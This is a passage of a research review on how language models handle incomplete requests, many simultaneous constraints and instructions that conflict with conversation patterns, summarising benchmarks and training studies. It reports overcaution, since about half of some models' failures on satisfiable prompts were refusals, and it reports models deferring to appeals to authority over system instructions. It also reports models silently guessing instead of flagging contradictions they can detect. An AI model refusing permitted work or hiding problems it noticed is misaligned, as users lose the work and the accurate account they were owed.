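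By the last turn, the model has all the information it needs, so missing information can't explain a wrong final answer. The researchers found that models tended to offer a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep building on their earlier attempts after receiving the missing details. Longer replies contained more assumptions. The two models that reason before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest and wrote longer replies.

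The researchers attribute most of the loss to unreliability. For each instruction, they defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores over ten runs, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability more than doubled. But four of the six tasks allow only scores of 0 or 100, so aptitude can stay the same on those tasks even when a model fails much more often. If a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the full instruction, but in only three when it gets the pieces, its 90th percentile is 100 in both cases. Its success rate falls from 100% to 30%, but the measures count the whole drop as unreliability, because only the 10th percentile changes, from 100 to 0.

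Restarting is still worthwhile when a model succeeds in three runs out of ten. The researchers advise people to open a new conversation and put everything they have said so far into one message, which the model itself can draft. Repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn recovered only part of the loss. Warning the model that the conversation would probably be incomplete and take several turns raised scores by about 1%.

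GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the only models tested on this point, had trouble even when a request was divided over just two turns, although the 31 instructions in this test were more complex than most. It is unclear how far the result applies to real conversations. The researchers think it understates the problem, since real users are less orderly than a simulated one. But a real user could also react to a bad answer, for example by saying that the profit can't be negative, while the simulated user only supplied the next piece of the request. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle divided requests better.

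### When every attempt agrees

Some systems that write code look for gaps in a request by running it several times. If the resulting programs behave differently, the request probably allows several readings, and the system asks the user a clarifying question. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested whether incomplete requests produce different programs.

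Richter and Papadakis used 378 short Python tasks from a test called MBPP, in versions that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each write ten programs for every version, then compared what the programs did on the same inputs. Depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the tasks. For the incomplete versions alone, the range was 50% to 66%.

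Agreement is a problem only when the shared reading isn't the one the user meant. With GPT-4.1-mini, all ten programs agreed on 56.1% of the incomplete tasks. They agreed and were all wrong on 32.3% of the incomplete tasks, which is more than half of the cases where they agreed. Some of these errors have nothing to do with the missing part, since the same model was unanimously wrong on 11.1% of the original tasks.

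One of the original tasks, which asks for the maximum value in a list of numbers and words, shows how this happens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's author wanted only whole numbers considered. The model's reading is sensible, and it is so much more likely than the others that the model keeps using it.

Ten attempts can also all match even if the model sometimes reads the request differently. If a different reading turns up in a share *ε* of all attempts, the chance that *k* attempts all miss it is (1 − *ε*)^*k*. With ten attempts, this chance stays above 5% unless *ε* is at least 26%. It takes about 300 attempts to rule out, with 95% confidence, a reading that turns up once in a hundred attempts. Richter and Papadakis put the cost of doing this for all 378 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at over $391.

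They also simulated the questioning system with GPT-4.1-mini. A second model, which knew the right answer, played the user. Questions raised the success rate on incomplete tasks from 32.7% to 51.3%, still far below the 75.8% that GPT-4.1-mini reached on the original descriptions. The system never asked about tasks on which all the programs agreed. When it did ask, it asked about a difference between the programs, such as how to treat an empty list, even if they all shared a more basic mistake.

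The analyst faces the same problem if she reruns her prompt to check the answer. If five summaries all include the chapter on costs, she may wrongly conclude that her request was clear.

### Guessing and asking

A model could also flag missing information without comparing several attempts. Wen and colleagues looked for this in three research agents: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with search tools. They had a model remove the scope, technical terms, preferences, or all three from complete research questions in three tests, then checked the results by hand. Earlier studies such as *What Prompts Don't Say* could check directly whether a reply met an omitted requirement. The agents' long reports are harder to mark, so another model scored them against a list of what an answer to the complete question should contain.

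The table covers the largest of the three tests, ResearchQA, with all three kinds of information removed. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Score, complete question | Score, vague question | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.61 | 0.22 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |

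GPT-5.4 asked for clarification most often, but in fewer than one case in five. The reports' citations supported the text about as well as before, so readers had little warning that anything was wrong. One question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil removal. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and the score halved. But for a question about how a drug works in moderate to severe eczema, leaving out the severity made no difference to the score.

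Wen and colleagues call the agents that did neither "unaware", which is a little harsh. They had checked that the shortened questions still read naturally, and a natural question about how an inhaled drug stops bleeding doesn't look incomplete. A librarian might also have answered it without asking for more detail. The marking also compares each report with a question that the agent never saw. If an agent only asked a question, its reply contained little that could earn marks, but that can explain only a small part of GPT-5.4's loss. Even if every reply that asked a question scored zero, the other replies would have averaged only about 0.26.

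Stating an assumption didn't seem to help. In three of the four conditions, reports that stated one lost more quality than reports that didn't. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents state assumptions mainly when a question is very unclear, and such questions would have led to worse reports anyway. A stated assumption may still be useful to a reader, who can see at the top of the report whether it covers the right patients.

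Models are much better at noticing missing information when someone asks them to look for it. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built problems from which they could remove a known number of facts. In a guessing game, for example, the model might know only that an animal can swim and that it is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Learning whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers will always be enough to identify the animal. The first answer is enough if it is a shark, but the model needs all three if it is a penguin.

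When models were asked how many facts were missing from a logic problem, they answered "none" only 0.6% of the time, but they were much worse at judging the number. When two facts were missing, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high, and no model picked exactly the right pair in more than 40% of the problems. Telling models how many facts were missing improved their picks only modestly. The models could do the reasoning itself, since they solved these logic problems when Huang and colleagues supplied the missing facts.

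The 0.6% figure has the same weakness as the SaliTrap scores, because every problem had something missing. The problems are also quite different from research questions. Still, the contrast with Wen and colleagues' agents suggests that current models can often tell when a request is incomplete but don't check unless prompted, much as they failed to mention that a car wash needs a car.

When models could ask one question per turn, they often stopped asking and answered before they had enough information. A poor first question did little harm if the second was relevant. On logic problems that began this way, 12 of 14 models got enough information almost as often as on those that began with a good question (within five percentage points). Continuing to ask mattered more when more facts were missing. In tasks based on medical guidelines, the order of the questions also mattered, since a doctor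 needs to know whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic before choosing the next examination.

### What a question costs

Huang and colleagues treat all questions as equally costly, and none of these studies measured what questions cost a user in time or patience. A rough calculation shows why it matters. Let *w* be the chance that the model's guess is wrong, *L* the time the user loses if it is, and *c* the time it takes her to read and answer a question. If the answer settles the matter, asking saves time on average when

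*c* < *w* × *L*

Suppose the analyst needs half a minute to answer a question and three minutes to read an unsuitable summary and ask for another. Asking a question then saves time on average if the model's guess would be wrong more than one time in six. For a research report that takes twenty minutes to read, the threshold drops to one in forty. But if the model asks five questions before writing the summary, answering them takes two and a half minutes, which saves time only if the guess would be wrong more than five times in six.

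Models can often guess right from an incomplete request. Huang and colleagues report that on a medical test called MediQ, a moderately sized model answered 60% to 70% of the cases correctly from the incomplete description it started with. A model that asked about every gap would waste most users' time, and people get angry when they have to explain what they mean by a flat tyre. Asking all the questions in one message would reduce the back and forth. But in two of the five fields that Huang and colleagues tested, models often obtained more of what they needed when they spread the same number of questions over several turns, presumably because each answer helps them choose the next question.

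The research agents seem to ask too few questions, given how long their reports take to read, but asking that few might be right for a six-word request for a summary. Training a model to tell these cases apart is a separate problem.

### When leaving something out does no harm

More detail doesn't always produce better results. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on programming tasks, both as originally written and with vaguer wording or one stated condition removed. On HumanEval, whose tasks consist of a function name and a short description, often with an example or two, removing a condition lowered the success rate by 11.8 percentage points on average. On LiveCodeBench, which uses long problems from programming competitions, it lowered the rate by only 0.9 points.

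The long LiveCodeBench problems repeat information across the description, input limits, format, and worked examples, so a model can often recover a missing condition from another part of the text. Removing a sentence from one of them tends to leave what this report calls an unstated requirement, which a careful reader can still work out, whereas removing one from a shorter HumanEval task is more likely to create missing information. This is a good reason to include an example in a prompt, even one that seems to repeat the instruction.

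The average changes were near zero because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Of the 1,055 LiveCodeBench tasks, the average model solved 41 only with the vaguer wording and 43 only with the original wording. One task was to find the shortest route through all the cities in a road network. The original text mentioned that a road could be up to a billion units long, and the model wrote a program with the wrong formula. When the experimenters deleted that limit, it used the right one. Akli and colleagues think that such details can steer a model towards a familiar but unsuitable solution.

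As support, they point out that on 69 tasks, at least two models succeeded with vaguer wording after failing with the original. But the ten models made 411 such improvements in total. If these had been spread randomly across the 1,055 tasks, about 58 tasks would have improved in two or more models. When conditions were deleted, 27 tasks improved in two or more models, compared with about 31 expected by chance. The effect may be real for a few tasks, since 15 improved in three or more models with vaguer wording, compared with about six expected by chance. Most of the gains, however, look like ordinary variation in answers that were already borderline. A user can't use this finding to improve a prompt because she has no way of knowing in advance which detail is misleading.

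### Whether a person would do better with the same text

None of these experiments gave the same incomplete requests to people. The closest human comparison comes from questions that people had already answered for one another. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected questions with pictures from Korean online forums, such as "How do I remove this?" above a photo of a fitting left in a ceiling. The people who answered seem to have been mostly strangers to the person asking, and had only the text and the picture.

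GPT-5 scored 48.0% on 653 of these questions, and 57.6% when they were rewritten to state what the user had left to the picture or to the reader's knowledge. The smallest model in the family, GPT-5 Nano, rose from 21.2% to 43.0% with the same rewriting. Letting GPT-5 search the web for the original questions helped it slightly less than rewriting did. The rewriting also identified things for the models, so clearer wording alone doesn't explain the gains. For example, where a user had asked whether there were more than "those 3 baby dragons", the new version named the computer game and the character who sets the task.

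The way the questions were selected ensured that people would look far better than the models here. Choi and colleagues favoured questions with an accepted answer or a lot of attention, and removed those on which three older models, including GPT-4o, had come close to the forum's answer. This step removed 87.6% of the questions then remaining. The older models had therefore coped with most of the questions as people had written them, at least by a fairly loose measure of similarity, and the 653 left are mainly ones where a person succeeded and the models didn't. A forum also has an advantage over any single colleague, because hundreds of people may read a question and only the one who recognises the game needs to reply.

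We can only guess how people would have done in the other studies. A programmer asked for the maximum of a mixed list would be no more able than Claude to tell that the person asking wanted whole numbers. She might be quicker to ask, but people can do badly when they can't ask questions, as the builders who worked from taped Lego instructions did. People probably have the clearest advantage when they receive a problem in pieces. Most adults who hear that Josh has sold his house would wait for the price before working out his profit, and if they did guess early, they would have little trouble dropping the guess.

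This would be easy to test with the students' descriptions. Experienced programmers could write the functions from the same text, without seeing the examples, and half of them could ask one question. If most of the programmers also forgot to round the grocery bill, the description would be at fault. If those who could ask did much better than the rest, and the models gained little from being allowed a question, the difference between people and models would be knowing what to ask.

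## Tests with many stated instructions at once

Suppose the analyst has learned from her earlier attempts and now states everything she wants. The summary must have no more than 200 words, mention the delay in its first sentence, name no staff, use no bullet points, and end with the date of the next review. The model doesn't have to infer or ask anything, but its reply can still break any of these constraints, and if it breaks even one, she has to try again.

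A long list of constraints is therefore risky even with a fairly reliable model. If a reply meets each constraint with probability *p*, independently of the others, it meets all *k* with probability *p*^*k*. At 90% each, a reply meets all of five constraints 59% of the time and all of eight 43% of the time. To meet all eight in 90% of replies, the model would have to meet each one 98.7% of the time.

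### From one constraint to twelve

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues released IFEval, a set of about 500 prompts with 25 types of constraint that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Each prompt had one to three constraints. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models now score nearly perfectly on it. Scores were lower in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), which presented each task in several close variants and gave credit only if a model solved them all. GPT-5 was the most consistent model, but its score still fell by 18%, according to Kutomanov (2026) in *Instruction Capacity*.

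IFEval can't isolate the effect of each extra constraint, because prompts with more constraints also have different tasks. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) kept the task the same and added up to ten compatible constraints. Their checking program found that replies met every constraint 57% of the time when there were five and 21% when there were ten. When GPT-4o checked the replies instead, the figures were 82% and 66%, so it missed many of the violations.

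Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models, most of them newer, on up to 12 constraints at once. Its test, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, draws on 36 types of constraint, and a program checks whether each constraint is met. The software that assembled the prompts rejected combinations that no text could satisfy, except in a separate group that Vasileva made impossible on purpose.

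Her sample prompt asks for a short essay about renewable energy with four constraints:

- The letter "e" must not appear anywhere.
- The essay must have exactly three paragraphs, each with at least two sentences.
- No word may have more than eight letters.
- The words "solar", "carbon" and "wind" must all appear.

This essay can't include "the", "renewable" or "energy", because they all contain the banned letter "e". That is the most common letter in English, and the prompts in the main test were a little easier because they banned letters ranked fifth to fifteenth by frequency.

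### Why so few replies meet every constraint

Averaged over all 15 models, the share of constraints met falls steadily as their number grows. Vasileva fitted this curve to the results for one to eight constraints:

average pass rate per constraint = 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

This gives 72.0% for one constraint, 56.4% for four and 40.8% for eight. It also predicted the held-back results for 9 to 12 constraints to within 0.2 percentage points on average.

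All eight constraints held in 5.7% of replies. If failures were independent, the expected rate would be less than 0.1% (0.408^8).

Part of the explanation is that 41% is an average over very different models. With eight constraints, GPT-5.5 met 80% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro met 12%. By the same formula, GPT-5.5 would meet all eight 17% of the time and DeepSeek almost never would. Doing this for each of the 15 models and averaging the results gives 1.5%, still well below 5.7%.

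A mix of easy and hard constraints raises the joint pass rate above the product of the average pass rates only if the easy ones tend to appear in the same prompts. Suppose half of all constraints always succeed and the other half always fail. The average pass rate is 50%, and two constraints picked at random both succeed 25% of the time, which is 0.5 × 0.5.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from replies that fail many constraints together, since concentrating the failures in some replies leaves more of the others perfect. If a reply has the wrong number of sentences, for example, several constraints that depend on sentences can fail at once. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on possible prompts were refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its answer between the required markers only 47% of the time. When it didn't, the program checked the whole reply, including any working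 notes, and found many violations. Its answers between the markers tended to meet every constraint.

Vasileva describes the failures as nearly independent because the correlation between pairs of constraints averaged only 0.067. But she took the median across models for each pair, which can hide a few models whose replies fail as a whole. Weak correlations also add up when a reply must meet eight constraints at once. In her comparison, the actual success rate at eight constraints was about four points higher than it would be if the failures were independent.

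GPT-5.5 did best. Its chance of meeting every constraint first dropped below 50% at seven constraints, compared with six for Claude Opus 4.7 and four for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other 12 models dropped below 50% at three or fewer. Vasileva's summary that reliable instruction following breaks down beyond five or six constraints fits only the top two models. Few people would call a model reliable if it failed nearly half the time.

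Some of these constraint limits are too low because reasoning used up tokens needed for the reply. Most models were allowed up to 4,096 tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 was allowed 16,384, and this change alone moved it from tenth place to second. DeepSeek V4 Pro's limit rose from three constraints to five when it was allowed more tokens.

### Which constraints fail first

Adding other constraints reduced compliance most for constraints on the structure of the whole text. Models almost always produced the right number of paragraphs when that was the only constraint, but they did so only 40% of the time across all prompts. Compliance with the required number of sentences fell from nearly 100% to 54%. Compliance with bans fell much less. Models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint and 90% of the time overall, while compliance with the ban on digits fell from 99%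 to 83%. Relative to its starting level, compliance with structural constraints fell twice as much for each added constraint as compliance with constraints on particular words and letters.

A model can avoid a forbidden word by choosing another when the word would appear. The number of paragraphs depends on the whole text, and a model can't take back a fourth paragraph once it has begun one in its visible reply. Kutomanov describes a similar result from Mittal, who gave models a second task, such as arithmetic, along with their formatting constraints. Compliance with bans hardly fell, but the share of replies that met a constraint on the end of the reply fell by as much as 50%. For the analyst, this suggests that a model will follow "no names of staff" fairly reliably but is more likely to leave out the review date in the last line.

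In Vasileva's test, the order of constraints in a prompt made almost no difference, so moving the important one to the top is unlikely to help the model follow it.

### What planning, checking and retrying add

Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. She first prompted the models to write a plan before the essay, which had no consistent effect. At eight constraints, her fitted curves give a pass rate of 64% per constraint both with and without a plan. A plan can set the number of paragraphs, but the words can't be counted until the essay is written.

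Showing the model its own reply and asking it to check and revise helped more, though unevenly. The share of replies that met every constraint rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, and didn't change for Claude Opus 4.7.

The third remedy was to generate five replies and count the prompt as passed if any of them met every constraint. If the tries were independent, five of them would raise a success rate of one in three to 87%, a gain of 53 or 54 points. The largest gains she saw were 22 to 24 points. The five replies nearly always differed, but they tended to fail on the same prompts. As with the hard and easy requests at the start of this report, an average success rate makes retrying look more useful than it is. Retries and revision moved the 50% limit by one or two constraints at most.

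Reasoning before the reply seems to help more than a plan does. When Xu and colleagues turned on reasoning for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B, the share of tasks on which the model met every constraint rose from 22.3% to 37.6%, and its replies became several times longer. Unlike a plan, hidden reasoning can contain a full draft, a count and a correction.

### Everyday requirements and newer models

One of the two parts of ComplexIF, a test by Xu and colleagues, contains 1,245 conversations with one to three formatting constraints, which a program checks. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in 48.4% of these conversations. On average, the models succeeded on 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Stating a constraint at the start of the conversation rather than just before the reply made no measurable difference, although models do badly when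 users give the task itself in pieces.

The pass rate per constraint fell as constraints were added in Vasileva's test, but not in ComplexIF. The difference may be smaller than this suggests, because ComplexIF stops at three constraints, and at that point the rate in Vasileva's test had fallen only from 72% to 61%. Xu and colleagues also kept a task only if a strong model met every constraint in at least one of eight replies. This shows that the tasks are possible, but it probably removed many of the harder combinations and so hid part of the decline.

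The other part of ComplexIF has requirements closer to what people ask for at work, such as keeping to a tone or topic. Language models graded most of these requirements. The tested models met 90.6% of the requirements in this part, compared with 37.5% of the formatting constraints. But tasks had 6.8 requirements on average, and the models met all of them in only 53% to 76.5% of tasks.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on writing whole documents. In most tasks, each constraint applies to one section. For example, the section on the history of the Ice Hockey World Championships must be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. In the rest, every constraint applies to the whole document. The scores are weighted averages over constraints, from 0 to 1, so they are bound to be higher than the share of perfect replies.

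| Model | Constraints on single sections | Constraints on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than its predecessor on any of the ten groups of tasks, so newer models don't always follow instructions better. The right-hand column is harder to interpret because GPT-5 nano, a small model, does as well there as GPT-5.5, which suggests that these tasks measure something besides the ability to follow constraints. Goldstein and colleagues also warn against comparing the two kinds of task directly.

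### Whether people could do it

These tests can be criticized for including requests that nobody makes of a colleague, such as an essay without a certain letter or with an exact number of characters. Most people would find such requests hard too. *LiveBench* (2024), a broader test of language models, kept only 16 of IFEval's 25 types of constraint because the others didn't reflect real use. Vasileva chose her constraints because a program could check them, which excludes most of what matters in a summary for a manager.

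The objection is a good reason not to apply her percentages to office work, but the arithmetic still applies. The rate for everyday requirements in ComplexIF was 90.6%. If a model met each of the analyst's five constraints at that rate, and the failures were independent, all five would hold in 61% of replies, and the analyst would have to ask again about two times in five. The true success rate could be higher if failures cluster, or lower if the judging models were as lenient as GPT-4o was in Harada and colleagues' test.

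Vasileva reports no human scores. She notes that five or six constraints is close to the number of items people can hold in short-term memory, though she doesn't claim that the cause is the same. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, since people can reread written instructions and tick them off instead of remembering them all. The limit also depends on how hard the constraints are. If a model meets each one 90% of the time, its chance of meeting them all falls below half at seven constraints. If it meets each one 99% of the time, that happens at 69. Kutomanov found that GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, got 95% of replacements right when given 37 rules of the form "replace this word with that one".

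How well a person did would depend on the working conditions. Writing exactly 50 words is easy with a word processor that shows the count and a few minutes to revise, but few people could do it while dictating, with no chance to go back. A model that replies without reasoning first is in much the same position as the person dictating, while the analyst is imagining a colleague with a word processor.

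### Knowing the rule and keeping it

The paragraph counts are good evidence that many of these failures aren't misunderstandings. Models that produce exactly three paragraphs whenever that is the only constraint evidently interpret the instruction correctly. Adding seven other constraints can lead them to produce four, even though the instruction still means the same thing.

Vasileva relies more on partial scores, which give credit for near misses. Replies that had to use every word only once scored 79% on average, although only 28% passed. She takes such gaps as a sign that models understood the constraint but couldn't follow it throughout. This is weaker evidence because most words in a short text occur only once anyway, so a writer who had never seen the constraint might also score well.

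One of her examples shows more clearly that understanding an instruction is different from passing the test. The prompt asked for seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted sentences, counted the words and corrected errors, but the sentences in its final answer had 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9 words. It clearly understood the instruction but failed because two pairs were each off by one word. Llama 3.1 405B wrote four sentences and then repeated the first three in reverse order. The program passed this answer, though anyone who had asked for seven sentences would probably have rejected it.

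## What training and attempted remedies show about the causes

When a model understands an instruction and still fails to follow it, some researchers blame pretraining, which teaches the model to produce likely text. Others blame post-training, which rewards some kinds of reply more than others. We can test either explanation by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the failures change too.

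### Habits from predicting text

In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argued that pretraining affects everything a model does later, much as people get back pain because the mammalian body evolved for walking on four legs. They predicted that models would do worse when the right answer is unlikely text, even on tasks where the answer doesn't depend on likelihood.

Researchers tested whether models do worse when the correct answer is unlikely text or the task is rare, using 11 tasks and five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 53% when it wasn't. For decoding a simple cipher, the figures were 51% and 13%. Rare tasks were harder too. GPT-4 did well with a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places but poorly with a shift of 12, which is no more complicated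 but over 100 times less common online.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. The odds of one word over another are their odds in ordinary text multiplied by how strongly the prompt favours the first. If the prompt favours the right word by 1,000 to 1 and both words are equally common in that position, the odds stay at 1,000 to 1, and sampling picks the right word 99.9% of the time. If the right word is 100 times rarer than the wrong one in that position, the odds fall to 10 to 1, and sampling picks the right word 91% of the time. Although the prompt is equally clear in both cases, the chance of getting ten such words right in a row is 99% in the first and 39% in the second.

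The analyst might run into this if she asked for a summary that starts with the report's last chapter and works backwards. Few summaries on the internet do that, so at each new paragraph the model would have some tendency to return to the usual order.

McCoy and colleagues claim that such tasks are harder for models, not impossible. They asked for answers without step-by-step reasoning, though they say such reasoning can raise accuracy substantially, and many newer models reason before they reply. They also left post-training out of their analysis. They guessed that pretraining matters more because it takes much longer, but a short phase of training can have a large effect. For instance, 272 examples taught a model to handle AmbiBench's ambiguous tasks.

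Pretraining may also affect which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that appeals to authority, expertise or consensus influenced the model's choice more than whether an instruction came from the system or the user. They suggest that models learned to defer to such appeals in pretraining. The behaviour fits that explanation, but models could also have learned it from post-training on people's ratings.

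### An instruction against a pattern

A conversation can make the wrong answer likely. In a task from *Inverse Scaling* (2023), models were instructed in the prompt to break a repeating pattern. All of them did badly, and among the larger models only two versions of GPT-4 and one of GPT-3 ever succeeded.

In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) studied the same conflict in 13 newer models. In one version, a user told the model to answer every question with "USA". The experimenters then inserted 1 to 50 exchanges in which the assistant answered "EU", and asked one more question. Five of the instructions required a fixed word or phrase like this, and another eight required a full reply, such as translating each question into Russian when all the inserted replies were in French. Each model answered 35 sets of questions for each instruction at each of 12 conversation lengths.

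The table gives the average share of replies that followed the instruction and the number of contrary replies at which that share first fell to half or less.

| Model | Fixed phrase, average | Contrary replies needed | Full reply, average | Contrary replies needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | more than 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
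| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

These models can write "USA", so lack of ability can't explain the failures. General ability also doesn't predict which models resist the pattern. With fixed phrases, the results did not correlate significantly with scores on a hard science test. The most resistant model there was Llama 3.3, which is neither large nor new, and Camassa and Shiller can't explain its success.

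Half of the 12 lengths had at least 11 contrary replies, so the averages overstate the risk in an ordinary chat where the model has gone wrong once or twice. When the task required full replies, nine of the 13 models still followed the instruction more than half the time after four contrary ones. Two further experiments on three of the models suggest that full replies help more because they are varied than because they engage with the question. The models easily stopped following the instruction when they had to read each question but answer with one word, and usually kept following it when they had to write varied text that ignored the question.

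Following the pattern can be reasonable. In one case, a model called Hermes-4 reasoned that the user had received French translations throughout and so must have meant French. The user had kept asking questions without complaint, and a person might draw the same conclusion, though Camassa and Shiller didn't test people. But in another case, Hermes-4 identified all the earlier answers as mistakes and decided to write "USA" from then on, but still wrote "EU".

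Reasoning before the reply helped a lot in the two models tested both ways. GPT-5.2 followed the fixed-phrase instructions 17% of the time without reasoning (10% in another of the paper's tables, as above) and 64% with it. With full replies, its rate rose from 57% to 92%. Hermes-4's rate rose from 2% to 68% on the fixed-phrase instructions and from 4% to 60% with full replies. Reasoning might help because it can bring the instruction back into the most recent text, but that was not enough in every case.

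Asking models to predict what they would do next had mixed effects. It raised GPT-5.2's rate with fixed phrases from 10% to 33% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 41% to 14%. Most models predicted that they would follow the pattern, and making that prediction may have made some of them more likely to follow it.

The best evidence about causes comes from OLMo 3.1 32B, a model whose developers released versions from several stages of training. After post-training on example replies alone, it followed the full-reply instructions 30% of the time when there was one contrary reply. After further training on pairs of replies, one marked as better than the other, it followed them 94% of the time. A last stage, which used tasks that a program can check, made no difference. Post-training can therefore strengthen an instruction against a pattern, but the final model still followed the instruction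 only 22% of the time on average across all 12 lengths.

Post-training also affects which instructions a model follows. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to say that it loved being helpful or that the earth is round 87% of the time, but followed instructions to say the opposite 6% of the time. Training on values and facts could explain the difference, although pretraining data also contains far more claims that the earth is round than that it is flat.

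In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models and found that about a third tended to copy an answer from a nearby example when a rule in the prompt required a different one. When they trained models on artificial documents containing a definition followed by a question about it, the models became more likely to give the answer that followed from the rule. The tendency to copy therefore comes at least partly from a model's training data, and developers can reduce it by changing that data.

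This gives the analyst another reason to start a new chat after several bad summaries. If three of them used bullet points, that pattern works against her request for plain paragraphs. In *IHEval* (2025), a test that includes formatting rules in conversations, scores fell from 79.6 to 59.5 as more of the conversation conflicted with the main instruction.

A user who stays in the same chat should repeat the rule in their latest message. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) placed two conflicting instructions in realistic text and found that models followed the later one more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting. A constraint's position made no measurable difference in ComplexIF, but those conversations did not deliberately include anything that contradicted the constraint.

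### What happens when raters see only one reply

Pretraining doesn't obviously explain why models guess when they could ask a clarifying question. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that the cause is how developers collect ratings. In the usual procedure, which builds on OpenAI's InstructGPT work (Ouyang et al., 2022), raters read a conversation and rank several possible next replies. A complete answer may look better than a clarifying question because the raters never see what the question would have led to. Zhang, Knox and Choi call this explanation speculation, but they tested whether a different kind of rating would change what models learn.

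Suppose four people ask who won the football final, and three of them mean American football while the fourth means soccer. An answer about American football satisfies three of the four, so a majority of raters would approve of it. In the new procedure, the model may first ask which sport they mean, then reply to each person's answer. If all four then get the right result, asking scores 4/4 and answering directly scores 3/4. A tie goes to the direct answer, so the model doesn't learn to ask needlessly.

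Zhang, Knox and Choi trained three small models on short factual questions, using other models to play the users. Compared with the usual ratings, ratings that took account of the next exchange improved F1, computed here over whole answers instead of words, by 4% to 5%. They also made a model 3% more accurate at judging when it needed to ask a question. So these ratings change behaviour in the expected direction, though not by much.

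Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations. A second model plays the user and continues the conversation several times after a given reply. Each version receives a reward:

reward = success at the task − length penalty + rating from a judging model

The length penalty grows with the number of tokens the user reads and writes, up to a maximum of 1. The reply's score is the average reward of the versions that follow it, so a question scores well if it leads to a better result without too much extra reading.

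They trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way to edit documents, write programs and solve mathematics problems. They compared it with the same model given a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions.

| | Similarity to the intended document | Programs that worked | Correct mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
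| Trained on whole conversations | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

Wu, Galley and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5% in task performance, but this is relative to low starting scores. The gains over the prompted model were between 1.8 and 4 points. The prompted model also sometimes asked unnecessary questions.

The CollabLLM paper tested the cause most directly on document editing, where it compared models trained with rewards for whole conversations against versions rewarded only for the immediate reply. Rewarding whole conversations led to better documents, shorter conversations and higher ratings for interactivity. The interactivity ratings are weaker evidence, because the training had rewarded a judging model's opinion of much the same quality. But in a separate study, 201 people used the assistants to write documents, and those with CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and spent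 10.4% less time.

These experiments support the idea that rating single replies encourages guessing. But they used small models, so they can't show how much of GPT-5.4's or Claude's behaviour comes from that kind of rating.

Newer models also fail to report problems that they can detect when asked. In He, Zhang and colleagues' *ConInstruct* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 87.3% and DeepSeek-R1 91.5% at finding constraints that contradict each other. When models received a request with such a contradiction but weren't asked to look for one, they rarely pointed it out or asked which constraint to drop. This is more consistent with training that rewards finished answers than with a lack of understanding.

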